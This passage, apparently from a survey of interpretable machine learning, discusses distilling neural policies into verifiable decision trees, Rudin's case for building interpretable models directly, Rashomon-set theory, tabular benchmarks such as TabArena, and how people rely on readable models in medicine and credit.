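Under the policy that always goes left, the robot's action differs from the teacher's only at the door, which the robot walks past. The policy that always goes right differs from the teacher's almost everywhere, but for most of the way the robot could still turn round and reach the door in time.

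A better measure is how much reward each decision loses if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Missing the door loses 300 points. Each step to the right loses nothing, except the one that reaches the right-hand end, which loses half a point. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, added up over a run, equal the difference between the policy's expected reward and the teacher's.

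VIPER's weights only approximate these losses, because they are calculated from the worst possible action instead of the one the tree chooses. In this corridor, trying to go through a door that isn't there ends the run. A wrong action could lose 300 points almost anywhere, so the weights would barely distinguish the real door from the rest of the corridor.

### What VIPER's creators proved

Bastani and colleagues verified trees for three systems, under very different assumptions.

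| System | Size of tree | What they proved | Limits of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes, plus a repair | The paddle never misses the ball | No friction, perfect bounces, and a minimum vertical speed for the ball |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Small changes in the measurements don't change the action | Covers five game states and doesn't show that the tree wins |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for ten steps | Simplified physics, starting almost upright |

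The toy Pong result is the strongest. The ball bounces off three walls, and a paddle guards the fourth. Five numbers describe the state of the game: the ball's position and velocity, each with two components, and the paddle's position. The next state is a linear function of the current one within one leaf of the tree and between bounces. The researchers could therefore write out 40 steps of play as a list of linear conditions. The solver Z3 then searched for any starting state that satisfied the conditions and led to a miss.

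Forty steps are enough for the ball to come down and go back up, because the screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step. If the ball returns to the upper half of the screen from every start in that half, the same argument applies to the next bounce, and the paddle never misses.

The tree had played 50 perfect test games, but Z3 found a start near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The neural network didn't fail from that start, although it may fail from others. Copying the network had therefore introduced a fault that ordinary testing missed. The researchers traced the failure to a bad decision in the tree and added a test at the top to override it. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked, and each check took less than five seconds.

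The researchers couldn't attempt such a proof for Atari Pong because they had no model of how the game responds to each action. For cart-pole, they also tried to prove that the pole always settles back to upright. Neither the network nor its copy met this requirement. Both had perfect scores, but the score only required that the pole not fall. To get a tree that passed, they had to copy a different teacher, a conventional controller designed to be stable.

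### What happens after ten steps

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) built 21 new VIPER trees for cart-pole and tried to verify each over a longer period of 200 steps, with the added requirement that the cart stay on its track.

Their program starts with a box containing every permitted starting state. It cuts the box along the tree's tests, so the tree takes a single action in each piece, then calculates where the physics would move each piece and repeats the process. Because the calculated boxes are slightly too large, the program can prove a tree safe but can also raise false alarms. The researchers therefore also looked for real failures by running the trees from up to 100 million random starts.

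None of the 21 trees passed, and 20 had real failures. The three with the highest scores all passed a ten-step check like the one in the original study, but at least two failed later. One of these failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts. By the rule of three, an engineer would need about 25 million runs without a failure to rule out by testing alone a failure rate that low.

König and colleagues also used the failures to repair trees that they had trained without a teacher. Their program traces each failure back to an earlier state and gives the tree extra training from there. In one task, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. None of the original trees passed the check, but 53 of 60 repair runs produced a tree that provably gets the car out within 200 steps from every permitted start. Extra training from ordinary starting states produced such a tree in 46 of 60 runs.

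Cart-pole was harder. The average number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no tree was verified for 200 steps, mostly because the verification ran out of memory. The trees' average score also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500. Cart-pole has only four variables, far fewer than a real vehicle.

### Verifying a tree but flying the network

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) verified decision trees but kept using the neural networks. Five simulated drones move around a 20-by-20 grid for up to 200 steps, exchanging coded messages, and try to reach three targets without colliding. Each drone's tree copies its neural policy. Trees given hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, matched the networks on 97.9% of decisions, compared with 78.2% for trees that used only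 the raw observations.

The researchers then checked 18 properties of the trees with PRISM, a program that calculates how likely events are in a model with random elements. The trees met 16, including all five safety properties. The probability of a collision during a run was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The trees reached all three targets in only 43.8% of runs, short of the required 50%, and also failed a requirement on how the drones divide up their roles.

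These results are about the trees, so Farooq and Iqbal needed a way to transfer them to the networks. If a tree and its network start in the same state, they behave identically until they first disagree. The network's collision probability can therefore exceed the tree's by at most the probability that they disagree at some point in the run. That is no more than the disagreement rate per step times the number of steps:

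network's collision probability ≤ 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

No probability can be greater than 1, so this limit rules nothing out. Disagreement during a run is almost certain. If disagreements were independent, a drone would get through 200 steps without one only 1.4% of the time (0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.014). Five drones would have about 21 disagreements per run in total. Even for one drone, fidelity would have to be at least 99.9965% to keep the limit below 1%.

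Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound is useless at these values and rely on simulation instead. In 10,000 simulated runs, drones controlled by the networks collided 0.2% of the time. The other safety results they compared differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the networks and the trees. This similarity may be partly because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two squares.

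The simulations are good evidence that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide in this simulator, but an engineer could have run the simulations without building the trees. The trees therefore add little to the safety case for the networks, though they may help explain why the drones behave as they do.

An exact copy of the network would solve the transfer problem. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts neural controllers into equivalent trees before verifying them, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network. Using the trees to control the drones would also solve it, because the proof would then apply directly to the controller in use.

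Replacement would still not make the 0.3% a strict guarantee, because when PRISM checks whether two drones collide, it relies on an estimate of the other drones' typical behaviour from 1,000 earlier runs. For a team of seven, the calculated collision probability is 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal say errors in the estimates could add at most 1.68 percentage points, and they describe the total as well below the 1% limit, but the sum is about 2.1%. For the team of five, they expect a more cautious calculation to give about 0.8%.

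### A proof is only as good as its model

Even a strict proof applies only to the machine and surroundings its model describes. In the drones' model, there is no wind, every movement goes exactly as planned, and the drones start at random positions across the grid. Farooq and Iqbal point out that the results don't cover drones that start close together.

Real sensors also make safety harder to prove. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified neural networks that steer a racing car using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The best tools could handle about 40 beams, while a typical scan has 1,081. In experiments with a real car, verification predicted safe driving well in some settings close to the modelled one. They also documented patterns of LiDAR faults, which a proof that assumes accurate readings would not cover.

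Replacing the network with a tree doesn't remove the sensor problem. The Atari Pong tree worked from positions and speeds that another program had extracted from the image on the screen. A vehicle would probably need a neural network to do the same with camera images, and a proof about the tree wouldn't cover that network's mistakes.

Proving the hospital's pump safe would require a model of how blood pressure responds to the drug. Unlike the physics of a cart and pole, that response differs between patients and can change as a patient gets sicker. Engineers could allow for a wide range of responses, but a tree that is safe for a typical patient might then fail the check.

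### Checkable or readable?

Each of the drones' trees has about 1,800 tests and 1,801 leaves. Someone who spent a minute on each leaf would need 30 hours to read one tree. Any single decision is easy to follow, because it takes at most 15 tests, but nobody could hold the whole policy in mind. Such a tree can be checked, but it isn't interpretable in any useful sense. The same is true of the largest tree Bastani and colleagues built, which has 9,757 nodes and controls a simulated running robot.

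Farooq and Iqbal suggest that people read smaller parts of the tree, with 8 to 15 nodes each, that lead to the leaves where collisions are likely. These parts could help an investigator understand a known danger, but they are less useful for finding an unknown one, because someone has to decide in advance which leaves are dangerous.

Readability still matters after a program has verified a tree, because the program checks only the properties that someone wrote down. A doctor who reads the pump's whole policy might notice that it ignores kidney function, even if nobody had thought to include kidney function in the requirements. Reading a tree can also help people repair it. Bastani and colleagues fixed their toy Pong tree by hand, which would have been much harder if the tree had contained 1,800 tests.

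### Making the trees smaller

If engineers have a full model of the machine, they can shrink a decision tree and check how this affects performance. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a hillside without hitting obstacles, and has a 10% chance of sliding downhill at every move. A tree that reproduces the best policy exactly has 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that don't affect the result, such as those for places the robot never reaches, reduces it to 21 nodes with no loss of performance.

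If the engineers accept a success probability up to 0.001 below the best possible, a tree with five nodes is enough. The robot goes up to the top edge, then right, then down. It is slightly more likely to slide into an obstacle than under the best policy, but the program calculates the tree's success probability before returning the tree. This check is essential because, as Kinská and colleagues warn, leaving out one crucial case can make a controller incorrect.

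*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) doesn't need such a model. It starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves copied from neural policies. Its most successful method removes the branches that the policy uses least, runs the smaller tree and keeps the change if the average score stays high enough. On a simulated moon landing, a tree with 1,024 leaves reached 90% of its teacher's score and one with 32 leaves reached 78%. Trees of around 120 leaves reached only 52–62%, so scores didn't rise steadily with tree size, and they varied a lot between runs.

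The trees did poorly on more complex movements even before pruning. On two simulated walking and running robots, the 1,024-leaf trees reached 46% and 56% of their teachers' scores.

Removing rarely used branches from a safety-critical controller is risky because some may handle emergencies. The check on average scores detects a harmful removal only if it noticeably lowers the average. It would not detect a failure like the one König and colleagues found, which occurred about once in eight million starts.

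### Training small trees without a teacher

Engineers can also train a small tree directly on the task instead of copying an opaque model. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) compared this approach with VIPER on 13 small problems, using trees with at most seven tests. Their method searches for the tree with the highest expected reward and in some cases proves that no better tree of that size exists. Within two hours, it matched or beat VIPER on 11 of the problems and came close to the best possible policy of any size on eight.

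Imitation works less well when the teacher's policy is too complicated for a small tree. In one problem, a walker has to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. On a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is the best possible policy, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the directly trained tree scored 0.68. VIPER's tree used some of its tests to copy the teacher's behaviour on the right side of the lake, which the teacher often crossed but the tree never reached. That left too few tests to avoid the holes on the tree's own route.

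VIPER did much better than Vos and Verwer's method at noughts and crosses (0.80 against 0.43), where their search would have taken more than two hours. Their method also requires a complete description of the problem, while VIPER needs only a simulator.

SYMPOL, introduced in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), trains trees directly from a simulator, gradually adjusting each tree to increase its reward, much as engineers train neural policies. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL was consistently among the best interpretable methods on a set of control tasks. The trees that König and colleagues repaired came from SYMPOL, so a controller need not be a surrogate to be readable and open to proof.

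### From simulators to real machines

Most of these trees controlled games or simple simulated machines, and a tree that works in a simulator may be unsuitable for real hardware. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) copied a neural policy that balances a simulated pendulum into a tree. They added random disturbances to the policy's actions so that the data would include recoveries. They also gave the tree an extra input that combines the pendulum's angle with its speed, which allowed a tree at most seven tests deep to balance the pendulum.

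The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test runs, each lasting 1,000 steps. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Al-Tamari and Kadour describe the pendulum's motion as proof of stability, but that motion comes from simulated runs. They also report that the pole swings by about 0.5 radians, more than twice the angle at which a run is supposed to end, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

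The tree also differed from the network in a way the success rate didn't measure. Each leaf applies a fixed force, so the tree kept switching abruptly between pushing one way and the other, while the network adjusted its force smoothly. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this switching could wear out real hardware, and suggest smoothing the tree's output. Anyone who did so would have to verify the tree and the smoothing together, because smoothing changes how the machine responds.

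*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) describes decision trees with 3 to 31 tests that copy a teacher model. They were trained on two months of data and evaluated on another 14 days. With enough tests, trees that grew only where extra detail helped came closer to the teacher's average daily reward than evenly shaped trees of the same size. Average reward is a reasonable measure for heating a building, but a surrogate controlling a medical pump would also need evidence about its rarest and worst decisions.

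Small neural networks may also be an alternative to trees. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) describes networks compact enough to run on robots with only kilobytes of memory, and checks their safety statistically. Statistical checks can't prove that a failure is impossible, but they apply to the network that runs the robot, so they don't depend on how closely a tree matches it.

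## Is the opaque model needed in the first place?

A hospital that wants a readable alarm can train a short decision tree on its past patients' outcomes instead of copying an opaque alarm. Rudin argues that people who build models for high-stakes decisions should nearly always work this way, and that having a surrogate is not a good reason to keep using an opaque model.

### Rudin's dilemma

The argument has four premises.

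1. A surrogate either matches the opaque model on every case or fails to match it on some.
2. If it always matches, it can do the opaque model's work, so nobody needs the opaque model.
3. If it sometimes fails to match, some of its explanations are wrong. People don't know which ones, so they can trust neither the explanations nor the model behind them. With 90% agreement, a tenth of the explanations are wrong.
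4. For most high-stakes problems, someone can build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the opaque one.

Rudin concludes that people should build the interpretable model from the start.

The second premise holds only if the perfect copy is readable. The smallest tree that exactly copied the breast-cancer forest had 890 leaves, so it could replace the forest but was too large for anyone to follow. The third premise is a little too strong, because a hospital that runs both models can see when their outputs differ and ignore the tree's explanation in those cases. It can't easily spot cases where the models give the same answer for different reasons.

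The dilemma is most serious for surrogates that explain an opaque model or that inspectors check in its place. It is less serious for a surrogate that replaces the model, because once the hospital has switched off the opaque alarm, the tree no longer has to describe it accurately. But anyone planning a replacement still has to answer the fourth premise. If a tree trained on outcomes would be just as good, there is little reason to build an opaque model and then copy it.

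### Explanations that are only partly right

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) and Fleisher (2022) compared explanations of opaque models with scientific models, which can be partial and still useful within a stated domain. For example, a formula that ignores air resistance gives good predictions for a dropped stone but bad ones for a feather. People still use the formula because they know when it applies.

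A surrogate can have a domain too. If the tree disagrees with the alarm only on patients with kidney disease, as in the earlier example, the hospital could show doctors the tree's explanations for all other patients.

This is a good reply to the claim that an imperfect explanation is worthless. Rudin comes close to accepting the reply when she suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since a summary can leave things out. But people know from physics why the formula fails for feathers, while the hospital has only test results from its own patients, and the domain may be different at the next hospital. The reply also gives little support to the other two uses. An inspector who examined the tree would learn nothing about how the alarm treats patients with kidney disease, and a tree that replaces the alarm has to make decisions about those patients too.

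### Loan applicants and defendants

The best-known evidence for the fourth premise comes from credit scoring. In 2018 the company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on the same data, with 23 variables and ten test splits.

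| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The additive model combines related variables, such as those about missed payments, into small scores and then adds up the scores. A decision tree with seven leaves was also right about 72% of the time and took eight seconds to find. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between splits, so the order of the top four means little. More importantly, the opaque models had no advantage. However, the data seem to cover unusually risky borrowers, so the comparison may not hold for all loan applicants.

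The other famous comparison is between COMPAS and a list of three rules. The list predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

- he is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences
- the person has more than three past offences.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar false positive and false negative rates on the Broward County data. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, any of which can be mistyped. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

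This comparison is limited evidence about complicated models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and its opacity seems to come from secrecy rather than complexity. It shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret formula, but it doesn't test a neural network. Rudin does also cite studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest no better than interpretable ones. COMPAS is also often wrong, so matching its accuracy is a modest achievement.

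### Why a good simple model may exist

Rudin's explanation for these results is that many datasets allow a large number of different models to do about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f of a given kind for which

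error(f) ≤ error of the best model + θ

where θ is a small tolerance. If the best model is wrong on 27% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 28%.

Models in the set can rely on very different information. On the FICO data, scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the boosted trees' error by 18% and the additive model's by 1%. Logistic regression depended most on the share of available credit people had used, which made no difference to the additive model.

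The argument that a large Rashomon set contains simple models is geometric. Every possible model can be treated as a point on a map, with models that make similar predictions close together. If there is a simple model within a kilometre of every point, then every circle with a one-kilometre radius contains a simple model. In that case, if the region of good models has room for four such circles that don't overlap, it contains at least four simple models.

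The argument's doubtful step is its assumption that a simple model is always nearby. Rudin and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a single deeper tree can reproduce any set of boosted trees, but that tree may be far too large to read, like the 890-leaf copy of the forest. Researchers have to find out for each dataset how close the nearest readable model is. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods as an easy first test. If the methods all score about the same without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and the harder search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

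### What noise does

Outcomes such as re-arrest are noisy, meaning that two people with identical records can turn out differently. Noise makes the Rashomon set larger, and a little algebra shows one reason. Suppose a model has an error rate of e, and chance then flips a share ρ of the outcomes. The new error rate is

e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

So the difference between any two models' error rates is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. If a complicated model was wrong on 10% of cases and a simple one on 15%, flipping a fifth of the outcomes (ρ = 0.2) raises these rates to 26% and 29%, and the gap narrows from five points to three.

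The lead also becomes harder to detect as the measured error rate rises. With 500 test cases, chance typically moves a measured error rate of 10% by about 1.3 percentage points and one of 26% by about 2.0 points.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how noisy data leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes complicated models fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases. Analysts notice this in testing and switch to a simpler kind of model. Among simpler models, a larger share is close to the best, which makes it more likely that a still simpler one will work well enough. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, ordinary testing led to shallower decision trees. On 19 datasets, the share of good models was larger among simpler kinds of model.

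However, a complicated pattern remains complicated when noise hides it, and with enough records a flexible method can average out the noise and find the pattern. The theory therefore supports simple models most strongly where outcomes are noisy and data are limited. It can't predict how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using one on a particular task.

### Why copying is harder than fitting outcomes

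Someone who trains a tree on noisy outcomes can accept any tree in the Rashomon set, but a surrogate has to match one particular model. That model's outputs contain no noise, because it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity even where there is none between simplicity and accuracy.

Two models that are each right about 72% of the time on the FICO data could disagree on as many as 56% of applicants, if they never made the same mistake. If two opaque models disagree on 10% of cases, any tree must disagree with at least one of them on at least 5%. A tree could be as accurate as either model and still have low fidelity to one of them.

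Even if the best small tree matches the alarm on only 85% of patients, a small tree trained on outcomes might be as accurate as the alarm while disagreeing with it just as often. An engineer can easily mistake the low agreement for evidence that the task is too hard for a small tree. This is a further reason to prefer training directly on outcomes, except where recorded outcomes are few and the teacher is good.

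### Images, text and signals

Opaque models clearly lead when the input is an image, text or a raw signal. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that very complicated networks dominate computer vision and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise. If a photograph shows a chair, the right answer is always "chair", so the Rashomon argument is weaker.

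Whether the opaque model is needed also depends on the form of the input. A points score can use age and blood pressure directly because each means something on its own. A single pixel of an X-ray doesn't, so someone first has to turn the image into a few meaningful variables, which throws information away. There was a similar loss with text in the hospital-coding experiment by Wood-Doughty and colleagues, where linear models trained on the true codes put fewer correct codes in their top eight than the neural network did.

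For images, Rudin proposes building networks that are partly interpretable. One design identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training images and adding up the similarities. For example, it might match the throat in a new photograph to the throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. A reader can see which parts were matched, but can't follow why two throats get a high similarity score, because a deep network still calculates it.

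People can also do the perceptual work themselves. 2HELPS2B, a directly trained points score that hospitals use, estimates a patient's chance of having a seizure. A specialist checks a recording of the patient's brain waves for certain patterns. Brief bursts of rhythmic activity count two points, and four other patterns and a past seizure count one each. A patient with no points has a risk of about 5%, and one with three points has a risk of about 50%. Struck and colleagues, who published the score in 2017, tested it in 2020 on patients whose data had not been used to build it. It still separated low-risk patients from high-risk ones, and they proposed using it to decide how long to keep recording.

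The score is readable because a specialist has already reduced hours of signal to six facts. If a neural network extracted those facts instead, the hospital would again depend on an opaque model, even though the final addition would still be simple.

### How large is the gap on tables of data?

Most hospital, court and credit records are tables with named columns, so the dispute about high-stakes decisions mainly concerns this kind of data. Evidence on tabular data used to favour simple models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by David Hand, from more than 15 years earlier, in which simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complicated ones. The 2020 paper recommends starting with a linear model, then trying an additive one, and measuring how much each step improves performance.

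A more recent comparison by Kruschel and colleagues concentrates on additive models. Billa and colleagues describe it as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues' own benchmark can't settle whether such a trade-off exists, because it included no opaque models.

Both sides of the argument must now account for tabular foundation models, large networks like the one TabDistill uses to choose combinations of variables. To make a prediction, these networks take as input the labelled records from the new task and the case in question. Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026) report in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* that one of these networks, TabPFN-3, can handle a million records.

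*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) found no useful gap between interpretable and opaque models in predicting who had ever had a heart attack. The data were 442,067 people's answers to a US telephone survey. On the main set of 37 variables, an explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model with some pairs of variables, had an AUC of 0.8430, compared with 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL and 0.8439 for the boosted-tree method CatBoost. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant, and even logistic regression, at 0.8405, was within that margin of the best model. Scoring 88,413 people took the additive model a tenth of a second and TabICL 19 minutes.

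A broader comparison is less favourable to interpretable models. TabArena is a public leaderboard that tests prediction methods on 51 datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results as of the end of October 2026. Methods earn Elo ratings, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on 91% of datasets. The table's last column shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, on average.

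| Method | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 38 with categories to predict | Elo, 13 with numbers to predict | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,410 | 1,416 | 1,514 | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
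| Linear models | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

The figures for the last three methods come from tuned versions that blend several models. These blends are harder to interpret than a single model. A single tuned boosting machine scored 1,220.

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the additive model on about 71% of datasets. The figure is 89% for numerical outcomes and 66% for categorical ones. Kumo-Tabular should beat the additive model on about 98% of datasets.

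A model can outperform another on most datasets by only a small margin. For a yes-or-no outcome, we can treat 1 minus a model's AUC as its error. If the additive model has an AUC of 0.80 on some task, the average errors in the last column suggest roughly 0.81 for LightGBM and 0.83 for Kumo-Tabular. This conversion is crude because it applies an average over very different datasets to a single one. But it is in line with *TabTune* (2025), which puts the typical gain of foundation models over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy.

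The best opaque models have also improved. In the first leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025), the best method's error was on average 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. By October 2026 it was 17.1% lower, probably because the leaderboard now included much stronger methods. An interpretable model that once matched the best available opaque model may no longer do so.

The gap also varies widely between tasks. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared interpretable and opaque models on seven datasets, four of which appear below. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight.

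| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Phases of a hand gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Type of forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |

On the credit risk and customer churn datasets, the better interpretable model scores within 0.015 of XGBoost. On the gesture and forest datasets, it trails by 0.19 and 0.10, respectively. The measurements in those two datasets probably determine the answer much more closely, so the larger gaps fit the argument about noise. However, the comparison doesn't include an additive model, so it may exaggerate the gap.

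Elhadri and colleagues also built a network that they consider interpretable, and it nearly closed the gap on gestures (0.634). Each prediction is a weighted sum of features that short rules describe. But few people could follow the model, because an average prediction on the forest data involves 115 active features, the rules cover only some of the cases that activate a feature, and some features have no rule.

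Rudin wrote in 2025 that complicated networks hadn't "made a dent" on many noisy problems and couldn't do so. The heart-attack survey supports her claim. As a general claim about tabular data, it now looks too strong because opaque models have a consistent lead on TabArena, although the leaderboard doesn't separate noisy tasks from others. A hospital has to measure the performance gap between opaque and interpretable models on its own data, using an additive model or an optimised tree as the interpretable candidate. A poor result from plain linear regression is little evidence against interpretable models, because a linear model can't represent a risk that rises with age and then levels off.

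Foundation models may also give surrogates a new purpose, because foundation models are slow and need the labelled patient records at hand for every prediction. A hospital with few recorded outcomes could train a small model on a foundation model's outputs and then stop using the foundation model. This would be worthwhile only if the small model outperformed the same kind of model trained directly on those outcomes.

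### Is it enough that the model works?

Some philosophers reject the demand for understanding altogether and defend versions of the view that tested reliability matters more (London 2019; Krishnan 2020; Durán and Jongsma 2021). Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a drug with good trial results is no worse because its mechanism is unknown.

The case for using an opaque model is strongest when it is more accurate than a readable one. Suppose 10,000 patients deteriorate each year across a group of hospitals. With the same number of false alarms, an opaque model catches 85% of them and a readable one 82%. Choosing the readable model means missing 300 more patients a year, so anyone who prefers it has to say what benefit makes up for that.

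Reading a model may expose a fault that improves its test results. Rudin describes a neural network that used the word "portable", printed on some X-rays, which indicated the type of machine and nothing about the patient's body. This shortcut would make the network look more accurate on images from the same hospitals. Tests at a hospital with different machines might also have revealed it, but somebody would have had to think of running them. Drugs differ in this respect because a pill's chemistry doesn't change when a hospital buys new equipment.

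The heart-attack survey has a similar problem. All ten models scored about 0.05 higher when given two extra variables, a past diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Both are often consequences of a heart attack, so they are useless for finding people at risk of one. No accuracy test on the survey could have shown this, because the test records contained the same two variables. But someone who knew some medicine could have found the problem from the list of inputs, without being able to interpret the model.

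The same study weakens another common argument for readability, that it helps people make a model fairer. With a single threshold, the additive model caught 89.0% of men's heart attacks and 75.4% of women's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues edited the model's curves and reduced the gap to about one percentage point. Using separate thresholds for men and women worked equally well, and also worked for XGBoost, although the curve edits were easier to inspect.

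A readable model has a clearer advantage when a person has to combine its output with other facts. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the formula would see this omission and could allow for it. If the judge knew only that the score was right, say, 65% of the time, they could not tell whether adding the charge would correct the score or count the same thing twice.

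The reliability view is a sound objection to accepting a model just because it is readable. A short decision tree needs the same tests as a neural network. How much accuracy a hospital should give up for readability depends largely on whether doctors catch more mistakes with a model they can read, and experiments can measure this.

### Two rules for companies

Rudin proposes two possible laws. The stronger one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. A company that sold one anyway could be liable for something like false advertising. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of interpretability.

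Companies can object that they can't charge for each use of three rules that fit on a card. Rudin sees policy as the only solution, and suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public. She concedes that too broad a ban on opaque models could drive companies away from areas where machine learning would help people.

Another objection is that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that a well-designed score measures things that matter, so people who try to raise their credit score become more creditworthy. This argument works for some scores but is less convincing for fraud detection, where criminals can learn from a published rule what to avoid.

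Interpretable models can also take more work to build. Billa and colleagues found that methods which search explicitly for small models took significantly longer to train than standard ones. This is a weak objection for high-stakes decisions, since avoiding a harmful mistake matters much more than saving an analyst's time, and the seven-leaf FICO tree took seconds. Such methods can also save time. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand to make a points-based questionnaire that screens adults for ADHD, before an algorithm called RiskSLIM helped finish it.

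A more serious difficulty is deciding what "the same performance" means. On the FICO data, results varied by two percentage points between splits, so almost any two good models could count as equal or unequal depending on the split. A regulator would need to fix a margin in advance, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did. It would also need to prevent sandbagging, because a company that wants to sell a black box has an incentive to compare it with a badly built tree. Rudin and colleagues note that decision-tree methods from the 1980s rarely find a tree in the Rashomon set. Rudin expects fear of criticism to deter companies from doing this, but that works only if outsiders can get the data and try to build a better interpretable model.

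Instead of a ban, Rudin and colleagues later proposed making interpretable models the default for many high-stakes decisions, particularly where outcomes are noisy and simple models have done well on similar problems. They would allow exceptions for models that are always right, for tasks where nobody needs a reason, such as outlining an organ on a scan, and for cases where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model. Companies would be most likely to claim the last exception. The weaker of the two original laws would help test such claims, because it would require companies to publish the results of trying to build an interpretable model.

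## Do people catch more errors when they can read the model?

Giving up some accuracy for a readable model makes sense if the people using it correct enough of its mistakes, which requires them to doubt it when it is wrong. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model, whereas a model is trustworthy if relying on it is justified. A polished interface could make doctors trust the hospital's tree more without making the tree any more accurate.

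Readability is supposed to help people rely on a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, call this appropriate reliance and measure it by whether people move towards the model's estimate when it is better than their own and ignore it otherwise. Asking people how much they trust a model isn't enough because, as *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) points out, clinicians may say they doubt an AI system's advice and still follow it.

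People can read a model before it goes into use, to look for faults anywhere in it, or during use, to judge its output for one patient. The evidence that reading helps them catch errors is more encouraging for reading before use.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced if-then rules, which were less accurate but readable. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

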